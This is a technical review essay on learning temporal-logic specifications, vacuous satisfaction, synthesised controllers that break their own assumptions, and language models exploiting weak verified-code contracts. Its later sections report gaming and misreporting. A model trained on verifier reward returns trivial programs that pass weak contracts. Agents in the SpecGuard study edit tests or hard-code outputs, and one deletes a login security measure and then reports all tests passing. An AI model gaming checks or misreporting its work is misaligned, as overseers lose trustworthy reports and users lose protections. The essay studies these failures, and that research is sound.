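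The comparison with random behaviour gives the same result. People appear only in the bay in this setting, so every run that satisfies G(bay → slow) also satisfies G(person → slow), and random driving can't satisfy the first more often than the second. Suppose it satisfies the first in 10 per cent of runs and the second in 40 per cent. After 20 demonstrations, the wrong formula, G(bay → slow), has a score 4²⁰ times higher, or about a trillion to one. More demonstrations of the same kind increase this ratio, which reaches about 10²⁴ after 40.

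A learner that only checks whether a formula fits the examples does not make this mistake, but it never gets closer to the right formula because the two propositions are confounded.

Even a recording with a person in the corridor may not rule out G(bay → slow). If the operator slows down for that person, the trace satisfies both G(person → slow) and G(bay → slow), because the second formula restricts speed only in bays. To eliminate G(bay → slow), a learner that only checks consistency needs either a good trace in which the robot drives fast through an empty bay or a bad trace in which it drives fast past somebody in the corridor. The learners that assume a near-optimal demonstrator do better with the corridor recording, because G(bay → slow) gives the operator no reason to slow down there. That assumption is useful if the recordings vary enough, but otherwise it can mislead the learner.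 One way to get the missing traces is to ask people to label new ones chosen for the purpose.

Learned reward functions have this problem too, arguably in a worse form. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues learned a reward from demonstrations on a small grid where an agent had to reach a recharging tile without touching lava. An agent that maximised this reward behaved correctly on the original grid, but when they removed one recharging tile, it went through the lava. The formula "reach a recharging tile and never touch lava" would have meant the same thing on the new grid. Formulas often transfer better than rewards, but only if the learner has found the right one.

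### Bad examples and the size of the formula

Bad examples rule out the formula "true", but the learner can still separate good from bad by an irrelevant feature. Zhang and colleagues describe a robot that moves between regions A, B and R, where R is dangerous. In the good trace, the robot visits A and then stays in B. In the bad trace, it starts in B, enters R and never leaves. A learner may return A ∧ X(G B), which requires the robot to start in A and stay in B from the next step on. This formula classifies both traces correctly, but it gives no useful information about R and rejects a robot that starts safely in B. A learner that must return the smallest formula does even worse, because "A" alone separates the two traces, and the robot could then start in A, drive into R and stay there.

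More traces would help in this case, but they may not in another example from the same paper. Two processes take turns to use a shared resource, and the analyst wants a formula that describes the algorithm. Given a single execution, an existing tool might output the formula "process 0 is at its first instruction". Every execution starts there, so no further execution can contradict it. Zhang and colleagues' tool lets the analyst require a formula of the form G φ in which φ has no temporal operators and mentions the critical sections as often as possible. It then finds that the two processes are never in their critical sections at the same time. This formula is much better, but the analyst had to know roughly what she was looking for to get it.

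### Noise and missing words

Noise can rule out the right formula. If the operator once drives fast past somebody and the trace is still labelled good, G(person → slow) no longer fits the sample, so a strict learner will discard it and return another formula that fits. A learner that tolerates some misclassified traces can keep it. With 20 traces and a tolerance of 5 per cent, such a learner may ignore one trace. But that trace could be the only recording of a person in an unusual place, and the learner would then be treating the most informative trace as an error, because it can't distinguish a wrong label from a rare event by counting.

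A missing proposition causes an error that no amount of data can fix. Suppose the robot may speed through a bay only when nobody is there, but the recording system has no detector for people and stores only "bay" and "slow". A run in which the robot speeds past a worker in the bay then has the same labels as one in which it speeds through an empty bay, so every formula classifies the two runs the same way. If somebody is present in 30 per cent of such runs, any formula will be wrong about at least 30 per cent of them. When all the examples are good, the learner cannot detect this error, because some formula always fits them.

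Designers can protect themselves by recording many propositions, such as the time of day, the battery level and the condition of the floor. But each proposition adds candidate formulas, and some will fit a small sample by accident. For example, if all 20 demonstrations took place before noon, G(morning) fits them too.

### How many traces are enough?

Learning theory gives a standard answer to the question of accidental fits. Let H be a finite set of candidate formulas and let the learner return any member of H that is consistent with m traces, drawn independently from a distribution D and correctly labelled. With probability at least 1 − δ, the returned formula will misclassify at most a share ε of new traces from D, provided that

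m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

A formula that misclassifies more than a share ε of traces classifies a random trace correctly with probability below 1 − ε. It classifies all m traces correctly with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such formulas, so the chance that any of them fits all m traces is below |H|e^(−εm). Setting this to δ and solving for m gives the bound.

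For a million candidate formulas, an error of 1 per cent (ε = 0.01) and 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05), the bound requires 1,682 traces. The number of candidates matters little because it enters through its logarithm, so a billion candidates would require only 2,372 traces. The error rate matters much more. The previous section showed that a policy can multiply ε by a factor c. With c = 20, keeping the final risk below 1 per cent requires ε = 0.0005, which raises the bound to 33,623 traces. For the 20 demonstrations in the warehouse, the bound guarantees only that the error is below about 84 per cent. Learners often do much better than this worst-case bound, but a small sample alone doesn't guarantee that they will.

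When every example is good, even a million traces provide no evidence about false accepts. The bound limits errors on traces from D, and if D produces only good traces, the only possible error is a false reject. The formula "true" never rejects a trace, so its error under D is zero. It meets the bound for every ε even though it accepts every trace that the designers would forbid.

Limiting false accepts with the same calculation requires traces of bad behaviour. If 1,682 such traces are drawn independently from some distribution and a formula rejects them all, we can be 95 per cent confident that it will wrongly accept at most 1 per cent of further traces from that distribution. Collecting these traces may be feasible in a simulator, but with a real robot it means staging 1,682 dangerous runs. Even then, the trained policy may misbehave in ways that nobody staged.

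Independence is also a strong condition. Twenty deliveries by one operator in one week share the operator's habits, the shelf layout and probably the same few colleagues walking about, so they may count as far fewer than 20 independent examples in the bound.

### Recovering a known formula

Researchers usually test learners by choosing a formula, generating traces from it and checking whether the learner recovers it. This way, they know the right answer.

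In *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested their learner on a grid with the water and drying tiles described in the first section, where wind pushed the agent off course once in 32 moves on average. In one experiment, the learner received two complete, unlabelled demonstrations and could choose any automaton over the four tile colours. The search took 542 seconds, against 617 for a baseline that lists automata in order of size. In the other experiment, the learner received a single unfinished demonstration but already knew that the task included avoiding lava and reaching a recharging tile. With this knowledge, it found a probable automaton in fewer than six iterations, and the whole search took 353 seconds, against 820 for the baseline.

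Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues attribute the remaining differences between the inferred tasks and the true one largely to the grid and the 15-step planning horizon, which left many competing automata explaining the demonstrations equally well, often with identical scores. They add that if a task involves avoiding a hazard and the grid contains none, the learner can't discover that part of the task. The researchers also deleted blank tiles and merged repeated colours before learning. This steers the search away from tasks that involve counting, which was harmless here because the true task involved none.

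Fahim and colleagues made the problem harder by corrupting the traces at random. They generated good and bad traces for ten combinations of a true formula and a type of corruption. In nine of the ten cases, the method allowed for at most one wrong truth value per trace. It was also allowed to misclassify up to 14 to 25 per cent of the traces, depending on the experiment.

Four of the cases concern an air conditioner that must switch on one step after a room is both hot and occupied, or G((hot ∧ occupied) → X AC). In three of the four, the method used by Fahim and colleagues returned G(AC → occupied), meaning that the air conditioner runs only when somebody is in the room. They acknowledge that this reverses the rule and leaves out the temperature condition. A controller that never switches the air conditioner on satisfies the learned formula but leaves people in the heat. In the fourth case,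 the learned formula was longer but no better.

The other six cases use standard patterns with two propositions, here called p and q:

| True formula | Learned by Fahim and colleagues | What the learned formula gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬q | ¬q | Accepts q at any step after the first |
| G(p → G q) | G(p → q) | Accepts traces where q stops holding after p has occurred |
| F q | q | Rejects traces where q first holds after the first step |
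| F p → (¬q U p) | ¬q U p | Rejects traces where p never holds |
| F p → (q U p) | q U p | Rejects traces where p never holds |
| G ¬q ∨ F(q ∧ F p) | (p → q) U q | Accepts traces with q but no p, and rejects traces without q |

None of the ten learned formulas is equivalent to the true one. Two of the six in the table are too lenient, three are too strict, and one is both. Fahim and colleagues call their results preliminary. They judged how close each formula was to the true one by comparing the two directly, and they leave a numerical measure of distance to future work.

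Formulas that look similar can have very different meanings. G ¬q and ¬q differ by one symbol, but if q means "the robot hits somebody", the first forbids all collisions and the second forbids only a collision at the first step. The permitted error rate may partly explain why a learner would return the second instead of the first. A learner that can misclassify up to a quarter of its traces and prefers small formulas will drop a temporal operator whenever the shorter formula stays within that limit.

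These experiments are small and use few propositions, and they don't show how often learners fail on larger tasks. They are also easier than practice in one respect, because the researchers picked the true formula from the language that the learner searches, so it was possible to recover. For a real robot, there may be no such formula. The designers may never have decided whether a person behind a glass wall counts as near, two of them may disagree, or the answer may depend on something that no sensor records.

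Restricting which formulas can be learned makes it more likely that the intended rule is not among them. According to Neider and Roy, Shah and colleagues look only for conjunctions built from a limited set of typical temporal patterns. This keeps the search manageable and excludes many odd formulas that happen to fit. But the search can find the intended rule only if that rule has this form, and finding a formula that fits the sample does not show that the intended rule does.

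The search usually finds a formula even when something is wrong, because a large enough formula fits any sample whose labels don't contradict each other. The size of the learned formula is a weak warning sign. If φ* exists in the language and the labels are correct, φ* is itself consistent with the sample, so the smallest consistent formula is never larger than φ*. A learned formula that keeps growing as labelled traces arrive therefore suggests that the labels are wrong, that a proposition is missing or that the intent is more complicated than anyone thought. If the sample contains only good traces, size gives no warning, because the smallest consistent formula is always "true", which has size 1.

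## Can an agent satisfy a formula without ever doing what it requires?

A nontrivial formula can require nothing on a particular trace. Take G(request → F grant), which requires a grant after every request. If a trace contains no request, the left side of the arrow is false at every step, so the trace satisfies the formula even if the system can't grant anything. This is called vacuous satisfaction, where a formula holds but part of it has no effect on whether it holds. Reading the formula doesn't reveal the problem, because the rule is sensible, so someone has to compare it with what the system did.

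### Testing whether a clause did any work

Beer and colleagues described an automatic test in 1997 for a restricted class of formulas. Kupferman and Vardi (2003), in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, extended it to CTL*, a logic that includes LTL. The test replaces one part of the formula with "true" or "false", whichever makes the whole formula harder to satisfy, and checks whether the system satisfies the result. The replacement is "false" if the part is under an even number of negations and "true" if the number is odd, counting the left side of an arrow as a negation.

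In G(request → F grant), "grant" is under no negation, so the test replaces it with "false". Since F false can never hold, the formula becomes G ¬request. If the system also satisfies this formula, no request ever arrived and the grants were irrelevant. "Request" is under one negation, so the test replaces it with "true", which gives G F grant. A system that satisfies this formula keeps issuing grants whether or not requests arrive, so the requests were irrelevant.

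If the system satisfies the original formula but not G ¬request, the model checker returns a counterexample that contains a request. A grant must follow in the same trace because the system satisfies the original formula. Kupferman and Vardi call such a trace an interesting witness, and engineers can read it to see how the system follows the rule.

Purandare and Somenzi say in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* that formulas that still hold after this kind of strengthening often indicate a fault in the model, its environment or the formula itself. The test would catch the warehouse robot whose map still showed the old loading bay, because its recorded labels also satisfy G ¬bay. It would not catch a person detector that misses only crouching workers, because the detector still reports everybody else.

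The test can also mislead when parts of a formula overlap. If p and q both hold, replacing either one with "false" leaves p ∨ q true, so each looks unnecessary, although at least one must be true for the formula to hold. A model also passes the test if a request arrives in even one execution, so the test doesn't measure how often the clause applies, which matters for a learned policy.

### Two routes across a frozen lake

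Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, turned the test into a measurement for trained agents. The main example is FrozenLake, a standard small gridworld in which an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. Bacchiani added two special squares, "act" and "reset", and used the formula

φ = F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset).

An agent that steps on "act" must therefore visit "reset" at that step or later. Two paths reach the goal in eight moves. One passes through "act" and then "reset", and the other avoids "act". Both satisfy φ and earn the same task reward, so the usual performance figures don't distinguish them. Replacing "reset" with "false" turns the reset clause into G ¬act, and only the path that avoids "act" satisfies the strengthened formula.

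The conditional vacuity score of a policy π is the share of its successful runs in which the clause did no work:

V(π) = P_π(F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G ¬act holds | φ holds).

The score is 1 for a policy that always avoids "act", 0 for one that always goes through "act" and resets, and undefined for one that never satisfies φ.

The environment may be responsible for a score of 1, since some environments offer no way to trigger the clause. Bacchiani therefore also calculates an environmental floor, the lowest score any policy could achieve while satisfying the formula with at least a chosen probability. For the reset clause in FrozenLake, the floor is 0. An agent could have triggered the clause and still satisfied the formula with the required probability, so a high score comes from training rather than the map.

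Bacchiani trained agents with three kinds of reward, using 50 seeds (independent training runs) for each. The task-only reward ignores the formula. The sparse acceptance reward is given once, at the end, if the whole trace satisfies the formula. The shaped reward also gives reward for progress towards satisfying the formula. Bacchiani then calculated each policy's excess vacuity, which is its score minus the average score of the other policies with nearly the same success rate and task return.

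| Reward | Mean excess vacuity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse acceptance | +0.237 | +0.145 to +0.325 |
| Task only | −0.073 | −0.190 to +0.033 |
| Shaped | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 |

Moves in this version of FrozenLake always have the intended effect, so a policy that always picks its preferred action follows a single path and scores exactly 0 or 1. The averages are therefore consistent with 44 of the 50 sparse-reward policies avoiding "act", compared with 28 of 49 task-only policies (one run never satisfied the formula) and 24 of 50 shaped ones. Even with the shaped reward, which did best, about half of the agents finished training with a policy that never performs a reset.

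None of the three rewards favours one path over the other. Bacchiani proves that this form of shaping leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, so the difference must come from the learning process, possibly because the agent acts partly at random early in training. If it steps on "act", it must also reach "reset" by chance to earn the sparse reward, so routes that avoid "act" earn the reward more often then.

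The FrozenLake result comes from one clause in one tiny environment, though Bacchiani repeated the experiment with larger and smaller rewards, other training settings and a second learning algorithm. Results differed in other environments. In Taxi, where an agent picks up and drops off a passenger, the added clause required a visit to a maintenance location after a warning. Every policy avoided the warning, so none made the visit. Bacchiani ran only five seeds per reward there, and classes the result as a feature of the environment. That class also includes cases where every learner happened to make the same choice, so the Taxi result alone does not show that the vacuity was unavoidable. In a water-tank task, agents trained on the formula had to switch modes to keep the level within bounds, and the clauses about switching were not entirely vacuous in any successful run.

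Weakening a clause, retraining and comparing the policies can fail to show the clause's influence, as Bacchiani explains. Without the reset clause, φ becomes F goal ∧ G ¬hole. Any policy that always satisfies φ also always satisfies the shorter formula, so it is optimal for both. If the two training runs end in different policies, the learner may simply have broken a tie differently. In a more informative comparison, Bacchiani trained one group of agents to visit "act" and another to avoid it. Every run converged on its own objective, and the two groups behaved very differently. Formulas can thus steer training strongly, but deleting a clause is often a poor test of whether that clause did.

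### What learned formulas inherit

People wrote all of these formulas, and the environments are small enough to calculate the scores exactly. The experiments therefore show a risk that also applies to learned formulas, but they don't measure how much worse learning makes it.

Learning does add one way for the problem to arise. An implication whose left side never holds in the recordings fits them whatever its right side requires. In the 20 warehouse demonstrations, nobody stands outside the loading bay. G((person ∧ ¬bay) → slow) fits all 20, and so does G((person ∧ ¬bay) → ¬slow), which requires the robot to drive fast past anyone in a corridor. Running the vacuity test on the recordings would flag both rules, because every recording satisfies G ¬(person ∧ ¬bay), but it wouldn't show which one to keep. Designers could then treat a flagged rule as a guess and either delete it or collect recordings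 in which its left side holds.

### Controllers that break their own assumptions

The FrozenLake agents avoided a trigger they could have met. A synthesised controller may go further and prevent the condition from ever holding. Designers can rarely guarantee a goal in every environment, so they often specify "if the environment behaves as assumed, then the goal holds". A controller can satisfy this by achieving the goal or by making the assumption false. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare the second option to a coach who promises to win a match if no player gets injured, and then injures one.

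In one small example, a controller must grant each request from its environment one step after it arrives. The designers assume that the environment will keep sending requests forever and will never repeat a request before the controller grants the previous one. Suppose the controller never grants anything. After the first request, the environment can either send another, which breaks the second assumption, or stop, which breaks the first. The specification requires grants only if both assumptions hold, so the controller provably satisfies it.

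*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) reports that synthesis tools regularly produce such strategies. In one example, a robot shares a six-cell maze with a moving obstacle. The robot must keep returning to two corners, and the designers assume that the obstacle keeps returning to the other two. The synthesis tool slugs produced a strategy in which the robot waits until the obstacle has moved up, then drives into one of the obstacle's corners and stays there forever. The obstacle can never return to that corner, so the assumption fails and the robot satisfies the formula without returning to its own corners. If the obstacle stays put at the start, the robot parks in the middle passage instead.

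A vacuity test detects both examples. Replacing the goal with "false" leaves the formula "the assumption fails", which these controllers satisfy in every run. But a controller that breaks the assumption in most runs and satisfies it in a few would pass the test.

Some repairs change when the controller counts as having failed. Both the maze and the request example fit GR(1), a widely used fragment of LTL in which a set of assumptions implies a set of guarantees. Standard GR(1) synthesis requires the controller to keep its safety guarantees at least until the environment breaks a safety assumption. This excludes the controller that never grants, because it misses its one-step deadline before the environment breaks any assumption. But Bloem and colleagues point out that never granting works again if the goal only requires a grant eventually, because the controller can postpone the grant forever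 without missing a deadline.

Majumdar and colleagues add a requirement that the strategy be non-conflicting, meaning that after any finite number of steps the environment can still satisfy its assumption. This rules out parking in the obstacle's corner. If the environment satisfies its assumption whenever it can, the resulting controller achieves both the assumption and the goal, and the extra requirement doesn't change the asymptotic complexity of synthesis. But the requirement depends on what could still happen, which a single trace doesn't record. No LTL formula can express it, so a learner that outputs LTL can't recover it from any number of recordings, and engineers have to build it into the synthesis method.

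Another approach, used in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008), is to compute assumptions that the environment can satisfy whatever the controller does. Bloem and colleagues consider this kind of condition rather strong. In the maze, for example, one robot can nearly always block another in a narrow passage. *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (2015) instead ranks the possible outcomes and prefers a controller that achieves the goal outright to one that achieves it only when the assumption holds.

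Examples can help too. *LTL Reactive Synthesis with a Few Hints* (2023) lets users supply traces that they want the controller to produce. It also describes an earlier method that generates such traces automatically from the formula to force non-vacuous solutions. The paper suggests asking users whether they want these traces, which is useful since only the designers know whether the robot was supposed to wait or to park in the way.

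### When the assumption was mined from data

All of these repairs take the assumption as given. An engineer who writes "the obstacle keeps moving" has some reason to believe it, but an algorithm may add an assumption because it makes the specification possible to satisfy. Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013), in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, start from specifications that no controller can satisfy. The synthesis algorithm finds a way for the environment to make every controller fail, and their method then proposes assumptions that rule this behaviour out. Somebody still has to check that the real environment satisfies those assumptions.

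In *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces*, Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues (2026) mine assumptions and guarantees together from good and bad traces. A specification fits a good trace if all the guarantees hold in it or if at least one assumption fails. It fits a bad trace if all the assumptions hold and at least one guarantee fails. A learner can therefore fit a good trace by including an assumption about the environment that fails in it. In the extreme case, if an assumption failed in every good trace and held in every bad one, the specification could fit all the data even if no good trace met the guarantees.

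GR1MINE treats the variables that the environment controls separately from those that the system controls. On 60 benchmarks of the right form, it always found a specification that some controller can satisfy. On 60 benchmarks of other forms, it found specifications for 38. A general LTL learner solved 18 of these, but nine of its formulas were impossible to satisfy and the rest were trivial, leading to controllers with a single state. Separating the variables clearly helps to produce usable specifications. But finding a controller shows only that the guarantees are achievable under the mined assumptions, and those assumptions may be false where the controller will run.

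The warehouse shows what may go wrong. G(person → bay) is true of every recording, and a learner that separates assumptions from guarantees could reasonably treat it as an assumption instead of a requirement on the robot, since it describes what people do. The specification is then

G(person → bay) → G(bay → slow).

Once someone steps into a corridor, the assumption is false for the whole trace, and the formula no longer requires the robot to slow down anywhere, even in the bay. Bloem and colleagues describe a similar danger in a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 planes at once. If too many arrive, a controller that does only what the implication requires might stop serving any of them.

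A mined assumption may also depend on the behaviour of whoever was in control during the recordings. Suppose people in the recordings always leave the bay eventually, and the learner adopts this as an assumption. They may have been able to leave only because the operator never blocked the exit. A new controller could park the robot across the exit, making the assumption false, and so satisfy the formula without delivering anything. An engineer can ask in advance whether the robot could trap people in the bay, but the learner can't discover that the assumption depends on the robot because it has no recording of a blocked exit.

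Engineers can revise an assumption after deployment shows it to be false. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) treats this as a learning problem in which the new assumptions must allow the unexpected behaviour and everything the old ones allowed. Replacing both the assumptions and the guarantees with "true" would meet this requirement but require nothing of the controller. Any useful method therefore has to preserve as much of the goal as it can, and the designers have to decide which parts they are willing to lose.

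### When vacuity is harmless

A building robot may have to satisfy G(fire → F evacuated), which means that every fire is followed by an evacuation. If there is no fire, there is no evacuation, and the designers are happy with that run. The formula holds vacuously because fires are rare and unwelcome. In another of Bacchiani's tasks, the formula allowed an agent to collect either coffee or mail first. Each order went unused in about half of the policies, as it should when the agent has a choice.

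A year without fires in the building still provides no evidence that the robot can evacuate anyone. A model checker can provide that assurance if it examines every execution of a model that includes fires, because the proof then covers the evacuation. If the assurance comes only from test runs or a simulator without fires, the robot can satisfy the formula every time and still do nothing when a fire starts. The environmental floor would be 1 in that simulator, which shows that the robot had no way to exercise the clause there, but a fire in the building could still trigger it.

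For avoidable vacuity like that in FrozenLake, Bacchiani recommends choosing a policy that exercises the clause, or retraining towards one, and adding tests that force the trigger to occur. The tests seem safer, because retraining a warehouse robot to approach people more often, just to show that it slows down, would make it more dangerous. It would be better to place the robot next to a simulated person and see what it does, so that the policy can still avoid people in normal operation.

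A low vacuity score is also weak evidence that the formula is right. The robot trained on G(bay → slow) enters the bay on every delivery and slows down each time. Replacing "slow" with "false" gives G ¬bay, which all of these runs violate, so the clause has a vacuity score of 0. If the warehouse is empty during these tests, the correct formula, G(person → slow), has a score of 1 because nobody is there to trigger it. A designer who chose the formula with the lower score would pick the wrong one.

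## Do optimised systems exploit specifications that machines wrote?

The FrozenLake agents that avoided their trigger learned from a formula that a person had written. When a machine writes the specification, a system trained on it may exploit its errors. The model that writes the specification may also be trained on a reward, and it can then learn to write whatever earns that reward, whether or not this matches the designer's intent.

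The direct evidence on both comes from verified code, where language models write programs together with proofs that the programs meet their specifications. A precondition is a condition that must hold for a function's inputs, and a postcondition is one that must then hold for its output. Together they form a contract, and a verifier accepts the program only if it can prove that every input the precondition allows leads to an output the postcondition allows.

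A contract describes one call of a function, whereas a temporal formula describes a whole trace. Code is a clean place to study bad specifications because a proof about code needs no model of a warehouse and no person detector, so when a verified program does the wrong thing, the fault is nearly always in the contract. But the incentives differ, because a model that writes programs gains from a weak contract whenever a short, simple program is easier to prove. The warehouse robot gains from a weak formula only if a false accept earns more reward. Results from code can therefore show that optimisation finds gaps in specifications, but the rates don't carry over to robots.

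### A model trained on verifier reward

In an MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a small open language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Each prompt contained a programming problem in English, a contract and an empty function body. The model made eight attempts at each problem, and training made the higher-scoring attempts more likely. An attempt scored 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it compiled but did not verify, and 0 otherwise. Attempts that altered the contract or switched off the verifier also scored 0.

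The contracts came from a collection that Tan had helped to build, which Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) describe in *A benchmark for vericoding*. The original problems are Python exercises without formal contracts. A language model translated them into Dafny, and a judge step checked the results. Bursuc and colleagues deliberately included incomplete and inconsistent specifications in the release, because repairing specifications is part of real verification work. They inspected a random sample of the translated specifications by hand and found a few that trivial programs could satisfy.

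Tan used 618 problems for training and 265 for testing, 883 in total. The benchmark's pipeline generated the same number of Dafny tasks from this source before compilation and quality checks reduced them to 677, so the model apparently trained on the unchecked set.

The average score on the test problems rose from 0.022 before training to a peak of 0.581. If v is the share of attempts that verified and b the share that only compiled, then v + 0.1b = 0.581 at the peak. Since b can't exceed 1 − v, v must be between 53 and 58 per cent. This looks like excellent progress for a model that could hardly write valid Dafny at the start.

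Tan then read some of the outputs. They had quickly become short, and they barely changed from one checkpoint to the next. In a problem called Cowbell Packing, the contract's only postcondition was that the result be at least 0. The model's whole program set the result to 0. The proof is correct, but the program doesn't solve the problem. The prompt included the English description, but the score depended only on the contract.

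In another problem, the model had to compute the remaining area of a farm. The contract defined a helper function with the value ab − a − b + 1 and required the result to equal it, so the model returned the helper's value. Tan calls both cases specification hacking, but the defects are different. If the helper's formula is right, the farm program returns the right area, so only the cowbell program is a false accept. The farm contract's defect is that it gives the model the formula, which spoils the exercise as training because the model never has to work out the area.

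It is unknown how often this happened, because Tan logged only five of the 265 test problems at each checkpoint and describes the inspection as diagnostic rather than exhaustive. The inspection shows that a model trained on verifier reward will exploit such flaws, as expected if optimisation favours false accepts that earn reward. It is too limited to show how much of the rise from 0.022 to 0.581 came from them.

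The thesis also defines a "hack rate", the share of verified programs that changed the contract or bypassed the verifier. A program that returns 0 when the contract requires a nonnegative number does neither, so it would count as a strict success. Protecting a specification from tampering is useful, but it doesn't fix one that was too weak from the start.

To fix this, Tan filtered the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored every Dafny task in the full benchmark from 0 to 3 on faithfulness to the English description, how much of the solution it leaked, and difficulty. The filter kept 1,149 of the 2,334 tasks, including only 196 of the 677 from the original source. The 71 per cent removed from that source were not all defective, because the filter also removed faithful tasks that were too easy.

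On the filtered tasks, the same 7-billion-parameter model improved from 0.003 to 0.247 and then fell back to 0.097 by the end of training. The difference between 0.581 and 0.247 doesn't isolate the effect of bad specifications, because the filtered set was also harder by design, drew on more sources and used a different output format. In a later run, a 30-billion-parameter model that received the verifier's error messages and had up to four attempts improved from 5.4 to 31.1 per cent verified.

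### Checking tasks before an agent starts

Tan's filter relies on one model's judgement of each specification, whereas *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) looks for evidence that other people can check. It studies coding tasks in which the English description contradicts the tests that decide success. Agents rarely report the contradiction and tend instead to edit the tests or hard-code the expected outputs. *SpecGuard* reports a cheating rate of 81 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, a corrupted test conflicted with a login security measure that the description told the agent to preserve. The agent deleted the measure and reported that all tests passed.

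SpecGuard runs before the agent, so it could also screen training tasks. One model instance reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a specification in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Another translates the tests into Lean. A third connects the two translations, and Lean checks the proof that no program can satisfy both. The proof is about the translations, so it doesn't show that the original task is broken unless both translations are faithful.

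The main experiment used 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software issues. The tasks' tests were altered to contradict their descriptions. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard detected 57 per cent of the conflicts and produced a machine-checked certificate for 51.1 per cent. It wrongly cleared 8.1 per cent and classed the rest as inconclusive. A language model that judged each task directly, by majority vote over five verdicts, wrongly cleared 39.8 per cent. SpecGuard's detection rate was highest with Claude Fable 5, at 72.8 per cent.

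The judge raised fewer false alarms on unaltered tasks (2.3 per cent, against 6 per cent for SpecGuard with Sol). A developer who also held back every inconclusive task would catch about 92 per cent of the conflicts but lose roughly 24 per cent of the sound tasks. That loss may be acceptable for a training set with plenty of tasks, but not for an engineer who needs one particular issue fixed.

Biyani and Dvijotham also audited 60 formalisations behind successful certificates. They judged 52 faithful, two weak and six spurious, so about one certificate in eight rested on a flawed translation even though Lean had accepted the proof. On 22 naturally occurring conflicts from software repositories, the tool reported nine, missed one and was inconclusive on twelve.

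SpecGuard would not have flagged Cowbell Packing. A correct program returns a nonnegative number, so it satisfies both the description and the contract, and there is no contradiction to prove. SpecGuard detects requirements that forbid what the designers want, whereas the model in Tan's thesis exploited a requirement that was too weak to rule out unwanted behaviour.

### Rewards for the model that writes specifications

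The writer of a specification can make verification easier by requiring less of the program. Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024) met this problem in *AlphaVerus*, which used a language model to translate verified Dafny programs, including their contracts, into Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. The system added successful translations to its prompts as examples for the next round. If a translation had succeeded because its contract was trivial, the model would imitate it, and trivial contracts could become more common with each round.

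They added a critique step to stop this. It first applies fixed rules to find known tricks, such as a statement that makes the verifier assume something false, so that any program passes. A language model then compares each translation with its source. Finally, a model tries to satisfy the new contract with a lazy program, for example one that returns an empty array. If the lazy program verifies, the system discards the contract, so this test would have caught Cowbell Packing.

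Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, deal with the same problem inside the reward. Their model receives a finished Dafny program without annotations and has to write the contract and the hints that the verifier needs. The reward has four parts:

| Stage | Reward |
|---|---|
| The output contains a usable Dafny file | 0.05 |
| The file compiles | 0.15 |
| The program verifies against the contract | 0.30 |
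| The contract rejects wrong outputs | up to 0.50, in proportion to the share rejected |

An empty contract, which every program satisfies, scores 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.50 even if it rejects no wrong output. A careful contract that compiles but that the verifier can't prove scores only 0.20. A model trained on this reward would learn to write empty contracts, and it might then need many updates to learn to write useful ones again. Huang and colleagues therefore give 0 to trivial contracts, such as one with the postcondition "true" or the precondition "false".

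This removes the worst case but leaves part of the incentive. A contract that requires only a nonnegative result isn't empty. If the rule for trivial contracts doesn't catch it and the program verifies, the contract scores at least 0.50, more than a precise contract without a proof. The fourth stage can't correct this because it applies only to contracts that have already verified.

In the fourth stage, the system runs the program on several inputs and replaces the outputs with wrong ones. For example, a function might return the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. For the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, the correct output is 5, and the wrong ones include 14 (the sum), 100 and 3. For the empty list, a wrong output is 99. A contract that covers only nonempty lists and requires a result no smaller than any element rejects only one of these four outputs, the 3, and earns 0.625 in total.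 A contract that also requires the result to be an element of the list rejects three of the four and earns 0.875.

The measured effect is modest. A model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote contracts that rejected 17.8 per cent of the wrong outputs before reinforcement learning, 19.1 per cent after training without the fourth stage, and 22.2 per cent after training with the full reward. For the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, the figure rose from 18.2 to 24.3 per cent, so the contracts still accepted about three quarters of the wrong outputs.

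Huang and colleagues also removed the reward for verification and kept the reward for rejecting wrong outputs. The rejection rate rose to 29.4 per cent, the highest for that model size, but fewer programs passed verification than before reinforcement learning. A contract that forbids every output would reject every wrong one, so this reward on its own encourages contracts that are too strict. Each reward limits how much the model can gain by exploiting the other.

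An alternative is to reward contracts that are provably at least as strong as an existing reference contract. The paper's example is a function that reports whether a list contains a given item. The reference contract requires a matching item to exist whenever the answer is yes, but does not specify when the answer must be yes. It rejects two of eight wrong outputs. A model trained on the alternative reward added a requirement about only the first item in the list. This earned full reward, although the contract still accepted three of the eight wrong outputs. The model trained with SpecRL wrote a contract that covered the whole list and rejected all eight.

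All these measurements compare the contract with the program. Huang and colleagues say that they measure how tightly a contract describes the implementation, and don't infer intent that is missing from the code. If the program has a bug, a contract that describes the buggy behaviour precisely will pass verification and reject every other output, so it will receive the maximum reward.

### Following the requirement or the code

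Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three language models 903 faulty C programs written by people for programming contests, each with the English description of the problem. They asked the models to write a contract for checking each program against its description, but did not tell them that the program was faulty. Since every program was wrong, a faithful contract should make verification fail.

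| Outcome for 903 faulty programs | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful contract, verification fails | 235 | 222 | 219 |
| Unfaithful contract, verification fails anyway | 156 | 103 | 109 |
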